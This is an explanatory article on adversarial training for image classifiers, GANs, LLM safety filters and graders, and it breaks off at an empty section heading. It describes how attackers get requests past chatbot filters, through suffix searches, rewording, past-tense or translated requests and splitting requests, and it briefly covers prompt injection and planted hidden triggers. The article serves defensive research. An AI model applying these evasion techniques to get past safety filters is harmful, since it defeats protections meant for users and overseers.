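# Adversarial training of language model classifiers and graders

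## What are adversarial training and generative adversarial networks?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine learning model harder to fool. An adversary, which may be a person or a program, searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong. The developers label those inputs with the correct answers, train the model on them, and start the search again.

Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers. Language model developers now also use it to train filters that block dangerous requests to chatbots and models that grade other models' answers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains through competition, with one network producing fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The two methods share some terminology and mathematics, but developers use adversarial training to get a robust classifier and usually train a GAN to get its generator,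 so anyone who wants a reliable filter needs to know which method to follow.

### Classifiers, graders and their errors

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class. A safety filter, for instance, sorts messages into "allowed" and "not allowed". Usually the filter computes a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen.

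Suppose a filter scores 1,000 messages, 100 bad and 900 good, and blocks those that score above a threshold of 0.5. If 10 of the bad messages score below the threshold, the false negative rate (the share of bad inputs that get through) is 10/100, or 10%. If 18 of the good messages score above it, the false positive rate (the share of good inputs that the filter blocks) is 18/900, or 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might cut the missed bad messages to 4 but raise the blocked good ones to 63, making the rates 4% and 7%. Bad messages can be very rare in real traffic, and then even a small false positive rate can mean that the filter blocks far more good messages than bad ones. With the threshold at 0.5, a filter reading a million messages, 100 of them bad, would block about 20,000 good messages and catch 90 bad ones.

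An attacker tries to lower the score by rewording the message. A bad message that scores 0.8 in plain wording may score 0.2 in some other wording, and then it passes under either threshold. No sensible threshold fixes this, so the model has to learn that the other wording is bad too.

A grader is a model that scores another model's output. Graders include reward models, which estimate how much a person would like an answer, verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct, and language models that act as judges. A grader with a pass mark is a classifier and can make the same two kinds of error. Its adversary, however, may be the policy, the language model that researchers train to score well with the grader, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the grader scores highly. Graders are no safer from attack than filters. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*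 that researchers routinely use language models to judge whether a text is harmful, although these judges fall short of human judgement and may be open to attack.

### Adversarial examples within 8/255

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model get it wrong even though its correct label is clear. For images, this can be made exact by limiting how much an attacker may change each pixel value. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each), and each number lies between 0 and 255. The standard limit lets an attacker change every number by up to 8. It is written as 8/255 because software normally rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

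Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put the definition as two conditions. Take an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, and write $\delta$ for the list of changes. The attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255},$$

that is, if the network's top class for the altered image is wrong and the largest single change stays within the limit. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such $\delta$ exists.

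People can hardly see a change of this size, so an altered photograph of a horse still shows a horse. The limit therefore lets a program generate any number of altered photographs and keep the label "horse" without a person checking each one. In text, even a small change can make the label wrong, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Researchers can't test every permitted alteration of an image. A photograph stored as 3,072 numbers, with up to 17 permitted values for each, can have so many variants that the count is nearly 3,800 digits long. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Because a better attack could fool the model on more of them, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues note.

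### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $(x,y)$ for an image and its label drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the unchanged images. This formula puts a maximum inside the average, so training lowers the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Finding that maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is the training.

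If the inner search found the worst case and the loss there were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network, whichever attack produced it. This guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the search.

Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each number in the image, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that number changes. The attack moves every number a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss and then pulls back any number that has left the permitted range (the projection, $\Pi$):

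$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10 they started from a random point within the limit of 8 and took seven steps of size 2. One such step, on an invented image of only four numbers, looks like this:

| | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number | 4th number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 64 | 200 | 33 |
| Permitted range | 112–128 | 56–72 | 192–208 | 25–41 |
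| Attacked copy so far | 127 | 60 | 193 | 30 |
| Slope of the loss | +0.03 | −0.12 | −0.004 | +0.09 |
| After a step of 2 | 129 | 58 | 191 | 32 |
| After projection | 128 | 58 | 192 | 32 |

The limit applies to each number separately, so the attack changes every number by the full allowance, even where the slope is small. Multiplying each slope by the change in its number and adding the results gives a rise in the loss of about 0.45. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 61% before the step (a loss of 0.50), it now gives that class roughly 39%.

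After the last step, the developers feed the attacked image to the network with its original label and update $\theta$ as in ordinary training. They then attack the next batch using the updated network. With the ten-step attack now common, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

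To test whether seven steps of hill-climbing was a good enough search, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The attacks ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack working from gradients would do much better. When they trained with a weaker attack, a single large step, the network overfitted to that one kind of alteration and had no robustness against the multi-step attack. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against the multi-step attack assigned every image to the same class.

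### How far the method has come on images

The wide network in the 2017 experiments got 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs right after ordinary training. After adversarial training it got 87.3% of unaltered photographs and 45.8% of attacked ones. The present figures are on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), sets the same test for every entry, a fixed battery of attacks called AutoAttack, and supplements it with attacks that outsiders design against particular models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the leaderboard shows:

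| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (best) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Another model once seemed to beat it with 75.28%, a figure repeated in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but RobustBench has since cut that score to 73.10% after a better-aimed attack. The first row gives the clearest evidence that adversarial training works, since an ordinary network that classifies 95% of photographs correctly scores zero under attack. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 models at this limit, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

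More computing power will not close the remaining gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They projected from a series of smaller runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. They also showed attacked images to a small group of people, who classified only about 90% correctly. Around a tenth of the images had changed so much that their original labels no longer fit, so even the 8/255 rule does not always preserve the label. The last ten points are therefore a fault of the test, but the gap between 74% and 90% is a real shortfall on what Rando and colleagues call a "toy" problem.

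Results are similar on the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection, at half the limit, 4/255. The strongest of the four networks examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) correctly classifies 79.7% of unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The researchers also generated 1,008 images without keeping to the limit, each of which one robust network put in one class and a second robust network put in another, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four networks matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but the design forces an average near 50%, because exactly one of the two networks can agree with the person on each image. The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people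 agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network can be protected against the alterations it was trained on and still draw the line between a lion and a golden retriever in a different place from people.

### Generative adversarial networks

To make those images, Reznik and colleagues used a GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had introduced the design to get a model that produces new samples resembling a given dataset. They trained two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Their comparison was with counterfeiters and police, each side improving under pressure from the other. The objective is

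$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second when $D$ gives generated images a probability near 0. Training pushes $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it, in alternation:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust $D$ to raise $V$. Repeat $k$ times (Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$).
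2. Draw fresh random numbers and adjust $G$ once to lower $V$, with $D$ held fixed.

In practice, *Generative Adversarial Nets* changes the second step, in which $G$ is trained to minimise $\log(1-D)$. Early in training the fakes are poor, and $D$ gives them a probability of perhaps 0.01 of being real. At that value $\log(1-D)$ has a slope of about −1, so $G$ gets almost no signal. Maximising $\log D$ instead leads to the same end point but has a slope of 100 when $D = 0.01$. The two networks also have to keep pace with each other, because if $G$ trains too long without updates to $D$, it may collapse and produce the same few images whatever random numbers go in.

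What would a perfect discriminator output? Fix the generator and look at one image $x$. Let $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be how often the real data contain it and $b = p_{\text{generator}}(x)$ how often the generator makes it. The contribution of this image to $V$ is $a\log D + b\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative $a/D - b/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{generator}}(x)}$$

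The best discriminator outputs 3/4 for an image three times as common in the real data as among the fakes. When the generator copies the real distribution exactly, $a=b$ for every image, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and $V = \log\tfrac12+\log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best discriminator achieves a higher $V$ against any other generator, so perfect imitation is the only solution of the game.

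The proof assumes that $G$ and $D$ can be any functions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the usual conditions for convergence fail with actual neural networks, and developers rely on practical tricks to keep training stable. $D$ may also output anything for an image that neither the data nor the generator ever produces, because $a$ and $b$ are both zero there and the objective doesn't constrain it. This matters to anyone who hopes to reuse a discriminator.

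### Which model is worth keeping

Adversarial training produces a classifier, and the attacked images are no longer needed once training ends. Each image carried its true label, so what the classifier learned from them remains correct.

After training a generative adversarial network (GAN), developers keep the generator and discard the discriminator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) lists uses for the generator, such as sharpening a blurred picture, predicting the next frame of a video, and turning an aerial photograph into a map. The discriminator learns to tell whether an image is real or generated, so it has to label a generated image as fake however good the image is. As the generated images approach perfection, the same kind of image appears under both labels, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

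Training a policy against a grader while updating the grader resembles training a GAN, with the policy as generator and the grader as discriminator. But the developer may well want to keep both the policy and a grader that can still separate good answers from bad ones, to check the policy's work after release or to train its successor. The grader's labels therefore have to record the quality of each answer. If every human answer is labeled good and every policy answer bad, as in a GAN, the grader learns to mark down correct answers because a model wrote them, and it becomes less useful as the policy improves. An altered photograph of a horse can keep the original's label, but someone has to judge whether a policy's new answer is good.

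## What changes when the input is text of any length?

Adversarial training on images relies on being able to change pixel values by small amounts. This lets an attack follow the slope of the loss, and a small enough change doesn't alter the correct label. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, and a person writing to a safety filter can write a new message instead of modifying an existing one. Researchers have mostly responded by limiting what the attacker may do in training, but every such limit excludes some text that real users can type.

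### Searching through strings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes everything else from these lists. The loss therefore has a slope, which describes how the loss changes when an embedding shifts slightly. But an attacker who types text can only replace one token with another, whose embedding may be far away.

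Take an invented model whose embeddings have only two numbers. The current token sits at (0.2, 0.5), and the slope of the loss there is +1.0 for the first number and −0.5 for the second. The attacker is considering three replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Change in loss predicted from the slope | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Token B | (0.4, 0.4) | +0.25 | +0.20 |
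| Token C | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The prediction is accurate for token B, which is close by, but wrong for the other two. Text attacks therefore use the slope only to shortlist replacements. They then run the model on each resulting string, keep the best one and repeat.

Text is hard to search mainly because the gradient is a poor guide to which tokens to change. Ten free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give $50{,}000^{10}$ possible strings, or about $10^{47}$, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about $3\times10^{30}$ years to try them all. A CIFAR-10 image has far more permitted alterations, but a seven-step attack can still search them effectively because the gradient is a good guide to changing all 3,072 pixel values at once.

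*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) measured how much text attacks can miss by testing them on puzzles with known answers. The researchers placed up to a million short token strings in front of a fixed prompt, ran each through the small language model GPT-2, and noted continuations that came up about once in a million. Each puzzle was to find a string that produces one of these continuations. The better of two published text attacks solved 11.1% of the puzzles and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The better attack had also succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, and anyone who trusted the attack could have taken that for robustness. When the researchers attacked three chatbots that accept pictures, they altered the picture instead of the text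 and succeeded every time.

They conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too. Later that year, other researchers published such a search, called greedy coordinate gradient, and the strings it found also worked on the largest commercial models (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*). Searching text was still slow. Schwinn and colleagues altered the embeddings of a Llama 2 chatbot directly and got the response they wanted in every case. This took 8.8 steps on average and was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks.

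This matters for training because the outer step can only correct what the inner search finds. Suppose a filter should block a certain message, and it gives the worst rewording the search finds a 90% probability of being bad. The loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1, which leaves little to train on. If the search missed another rewording that gets a probability of 2%, the true worst-case loss is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. A failed search can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so a low training loss on text may mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker was weak.

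### Who labels a new example?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which rules real attackers have to follow. They described five sets of rules and looked for a real product or service to match each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version of a given original that no person can tell from it | None found |
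| Any version of a given original that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary to a person | A television advertisement that gives hidden orders to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam email and malware |
| Anything at all | A device or mask that unlocks a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

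*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found no real security problem in which an attacker could make only imperceptible changes. Most of the image research it surveyed used limits close to that rule, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Like a spammer, someone trying to get a forbidden request past a filter can use any wording that still asks for the same thing, and the developers have no original text whose label they can copy.

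An automatic search makes this worse, because the easiest way to lower a filter's score is often to make the message harmless. A program that starts from a question about making a poison may end with a question about treating poisoning, which the filter correctly gives a low score. If the developers add the new question to the training data with the old label, they train the filter to block people who need help. A person or a second model has to check what the search produces, and the second model can also make mistakes.

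*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out rules for a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. Defenders would enter a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would have full access to the model, and would win if every human judge agreed that a picture plainly showed one of the two and the model confidently answered the other. To stop models from abstaining all the time, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first model to survive 90 days would take half the prize money. The organisers planned to accept at most ten pictures a day from each team, because people had to look at every one.

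They chose birds and bicycles because people can classify those reliably in any picture. It is seldom as clear whether a text is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that even people may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Requiring judges to be unanimous would exclude many of the borderline cases that a filter has to classify every day. Developers can hire contractors to label text, but then the speed of the loop depends on how fast people read.

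Researchers can partly avoid this problem for chatbots by ignoring the prompt's label and checking the answer instead, because a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt was. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) treats prompts as triggers whose meaning may change during the attack. Much of the research on inner searches that need less compute trains the chatbot itself to refuse, and treats refusal as the equivalent of "not allowed". A separate filter that reads only the prompt can't use this method.

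### Swapped words and added suffixes

The simplest way to know the correct label for an attacker's text is to allow only small edits to a message that already has one. Suppose an attacker may replace up to three words of a 20-word message, each with one of five listed synonyms. That gives 147,351 versions, few enough for a program to try them all, and nearly all of them keep the original meaning. But the attacker can't reorder the message, translate it, put it inside a story or write a new one.

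Narrow rules of this kind can also mislead. Schwinn and colleagues examined a defence with a mathematical guarantee, in which a second model checks every piece of the incoming text for a harmful request. The guarantee covers only attacks that add text to the harmful request without changing its wording. Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker reword the request as well, and showed an example in which the defence no longer caught it.

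The most studied of these limits is still the one that only lets the attacker add text. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens, called a suffix, to put after it. Since the request is unchanged, its label is still correct. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but they take longer to find, so training against them is slow. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, concluded that training on suffixes with length on the order of $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to protect against suffixes of length $M$.

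They proved this for a much simpler model than a chatbot. The prompt consists of $N$ solved examples of a linear rule, $y = w\cdot x$, followed by a new $x$ for which the model has to give $y$. The rule $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the examples. The attacker adds $M$ more examples at the end and may move each added $x$ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected error is at most a fixed multiple of

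$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + \frac{N^2 M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each $x$. The square root comes from the two exponents. The damage from a suffix grows with the square of its length. Training against a suffix shrinks the model's weights, by a factor that also grows roughly with the square of the length, and the error depends on the weights squared, which gives the fourth power. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the numerator grows 16-fold, and doubling the training suffix makes up for it.

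The proof needs a good many assumptions:

- The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, and training starts from specially chosen weights and runs forever.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the inner maximum itself was too hard to analyse.
- The suffix is not much longer than the prompt, and $\epsilon$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$.
- The attacker can move each $x$ continuously, as in an image, and wants any wrong answer, whereas a person attacking a chatbot has to choose tokens and wants a particular harmful answer.

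The bound itself is also weak because, in the full theorem, its constant part is four times the error of a model that answers zero to every question. The theorem can therefore bound the extra damage from long suffixes, but it can't show that the trained model performs well.

The experiments on real chatbots are stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, found with greedy coordinate gradient, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens cut the attack success rate by at least 30% at every length they tested. When the attack was the one used in training, the success rate rose clearly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models. With other suffix attacks, the pattern held on only some models, in part because some of those attacks hardly ever succeeded after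 training. Using shorter suffixes saved a modest amount of training time. Vicuna took 13.8 hours to train with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

Training on longer suffixes did not bring the same benefit against an attack that rewords the request instead of adding a suffix. In one test, where another language model did the rewording, the attack succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. The test used only 100 requests, so some of the difference between 42% and 55% may be chance, but there is no sign that a better defence against suffixes is also a better defence against rewording.

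### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Developers can avoid the slow search by attacking the embeddings, which are ordinary numbers, with the same method used on pixels. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this with a classifier of film reviews. They computed the slope $g$ of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to all the embeddings in a review, then moved the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, $r = -\epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because the model could otherwise have made any perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings.

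They also used virtual adversarial training, which needs no label. It looks for the shift that changes the model's output most, and trains the model to give the same output with and without that shift. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) set out the general method in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. It needs at most two extra forward and backward passes through the network. On the film reviews, virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, with the help of 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Random shifts helped less than adversarial ones. The labelling problem remains, because if the model is already wrong about a message, virtual adversarial training makes it wrong about the neighbouring points too.

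Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did not offer the method as a defence. A shifted embedding generally matches no word, and an attacker normally can't reach the embeddings anyway. Researchers have since turned it into one, called continuous adversarial training. For a harmful request $x$ with embeddings $\mathcal{E}(x)$, a harmful answer $y$ and a refusal $\tilde{y}$, the inner search looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \log p_\theta\big(y \mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta\big),$$

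which is the shift, of at most $\epsilon$ for each token, that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer step makes the refusal more likely than the harmful answer at that point, and trains on ordinary questions at the same time so that the chatbot stays useful.

If the permitted region around a token contains the embeddings of other tokens, a model that resists every shift in the region also resists replacing the original token with any of those tokens. Many of the shifts correspond to no text, so the attacker in training is in one respect stronger than any real one. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical account of why training against these shifts helps against typed attacks. They again used the linear-rule problem, with an embedding step added, and proved an error bound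 that falls as the permitted shift in training grows. The bound also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and penalizing that unevenness gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six real models.

It is uncertain whether the embedding search improves on training with text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of the search on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. The attack success rate was between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% after the same training on a fixed set of text attacks, and the developers went back to searching text. The comparison is direct, but it covers one model and one benchmark, and the baseline was already low. MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the embedding search, takes about as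 long as the embedding search alone, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

Hu and colleagues point to a different gap, in which requests the training covers. A chatbot trained in this way may refuse a request that carries an elaborate attack string, then answer it when the user puts it in the past tense or translates it. The search explores only the area around each training request, and the reworded request is not near any of them. Hu and colleagues filled in such requests with a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts that might lead to a given answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best against the chatbot, and ran the embedding search around those. The resulting models resisted a range of attacks considerably better than models trained with earlier methods. Hu and colleagues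 also proved that the average worst-case loss over generated prompts differs from that over real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is a ceiling on the loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator's prompts depart from real ones. They assumed that $\varepsilon$ is small without proving it.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further inside, to the activations, the numbers that a layer in the middle of the network passes on. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) applied it to image classifiers, whose inner layers remained easy to attack after ordinary adversarial training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, had a different aim. They wanted to protect a model against failures for which the developers have no example. If the early layers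 compute $f$ and the rest compute $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The argument for searching over a model's inner activations is that inner layers represent concepts more compactly, so a small shift there can cause a failure that only a very unusual input would otherwise produce. But some of the activations the search reaches can't arise from any real input.

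Latent training had a large advantage over attacking the pixels on photographs, but its advantage on text was small. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to spot descriptions of people being injured, and tested it on examples that people had written to fool earlier classifiers. On a measure combining accuracy on those examples and on ordinary text, latent training improved the classifier by only 1.1% more than embedding training did. It was also harder to set up, because the result depended on the choice of layer and nobody can say what a shift of a given size means in each layer. In some runs on a chatbot, every kind of training the researchers tried strengthened hidden triggers that they had planted and hoped to remove. They left targeted attacks, which push the activations towards a particular harmful behaviour, to later work. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation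 of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version.

### Would smaller problems help?

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems now studied in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem. An image classifier has one task and its errors are easy to recognise, whereas a chatbot has no single task and "harmful" has no formal definition. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but has discovered nothing. An attacker with a copy of the model may also retrain it or remove parts of it. This would make no sense against an image classifier, because the attacker could simply train it to make errors.

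They attribute the difficulty of solving these problems to the missing definition. Without a formula for success, an automatic search has to aim at a stand-in, such as getting the chatbot to begin its answer with "Sure", and they report that people still find worse inputs by hand. Guarantees require a bounded set of inputs, and text of any length has no such bound. Developers therefore train against known attacks or shift the model's activations, and they cannot calculate how much security they have gained.

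Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that preventing harmful answers could be easier than classifying images, because the rule is the same in every context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others are that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that newer models may do better against typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They want researchers who study the science, rather than the security of a particular product, to choose narrow, formally defined problems.

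*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case and suggests examples of such problems. Researchers could test whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Or they could train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a certain hidden input. A successful prompt would then be known to exist, so any search that didn't find one must have failed. The GPT-2 puzzles have the same property, and they exposed weak attacks whose failures would otherwise have been taken as evidence of robustness.

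Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues give the main counter-argument themselves. Image classifiers trained to resist tiny pixel changes can still fail when the colours change, and people, not automatic searches, discovered that putting a request in the past tense gets it past most chatbots. A secret-key problem would be a good test of the inner search, where adversarial training on text is weakest, but it would not test how a model handles requests that the developers never thought of. Schwinn and colleagues also see one advantage in text, which is that another model can read the meaning of a harmful request or answer. Separate classifiers that check both have given strong results. Detectors for altered images have to spot changes too small to see, and most of them failed.

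## What happens when people attack a text classifier and it is retrained?

Automatic searches for adversarial text are weak and often change the meaning so that the original label is no longer correct, so several groups of researchers have hired people to write the attacks. A person can rewrite a message completely and still judge what the new version means. These experiments began in 2019 and used the same loop of attack and retraining as the work on images. The retrained classifiers usually became harder to fool with the kind of attack they had seen, but there is much less evidence that they improved in other ways.

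### Three rounds of offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) repeatedly attacked and retrained a filter for offensive messages. They first trained a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier marked as safe but that no one should send to a friendly stranger online. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, mixed them with nine times as many harmless lines from friendly chats, retrained the classifier and asked crowdworkers to attack it again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

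The workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Only 1.2% of the third-round attacks contained profanity, compared with 18.2% of the offensive messages written by a comparison group that had no classifier to beat. Attackers relied instead on negation, figures of speech and insults that make sense only to someone who knows a certain fact.

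The comparison group also separates the effect of the attacks from the effect of extra data. Dinan and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. A classifier trained on 3,000 messages from the comparison group scored 41.8 on the attacks from all three rounds, while one trained on 3,000 attacks scored 67.6.

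This robustness came with more false positives on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The classifier from the third round caught 86.1% of the offensive comments, up from 81.5%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. On the test set of about 16,000 comments, that is roughly 65 more offensive comments caught and 300 more harmless ones flagged. During these rounds, nobody searched for harmless messages that the classifier blocked, and the new harmless examples were all small talk.

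Next, the researchers let workers reply to a conversation instead of writing a single message. The average score against the third-round classifier, which had been retrained on single-message attacks, went back up to 2.89. A reply can be cruel without containing a cruel word, such as "yes" to someone asking whether to hurt themselves. After retraining on these replies, the classifier had an F1 of 66.4 when it was given the conversation as well as the reply, compared with 59.0 when it was given only the reply.

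### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the same idea to natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Workers received a passage and a target answer, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model chose a different one. They saw the model's probabilities after each try. Other workers then checked the target answer for each successful statement, and the researchers discarded any statement on which the writer and checkers could not agree.

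The model made confirmed errors on 18.3% of the statements in the first round, 8.1% in the second, and 8.6% in the third, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other sources. The median number of tries needed to fool the model rose from two to four. These changes can't all be attributed to retraining, because Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT, the model under attack, with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round.

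BERT's results are more informative about retraining. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the test sets from each round. Random guessing would get 33%. The attackers in rounds 2 and 3 were trying to fool RoBERTa, not BERT.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| + round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
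| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

This model's accuracy on the round 1 test set is zero by design, since the set contains only statements that fooled it. Training on round 1 data raised accuracy on round 2 by less than four points, and on round 3 by half a point. But accuracy rose by about 13 points when the training data included examples from the same round as the test set. Accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks fell by about a point or less, a much smaller drop than Dinan and colleagues had found.

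Test sets that people write to fool a model are hard to interpret. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared many models on several such sets and found that models generally do worse on a set when its writers were trying to fool a stronger model. It found inconclusive evidence on whether these sets are unfair to the model under attack.

### Redwood's injury classifier

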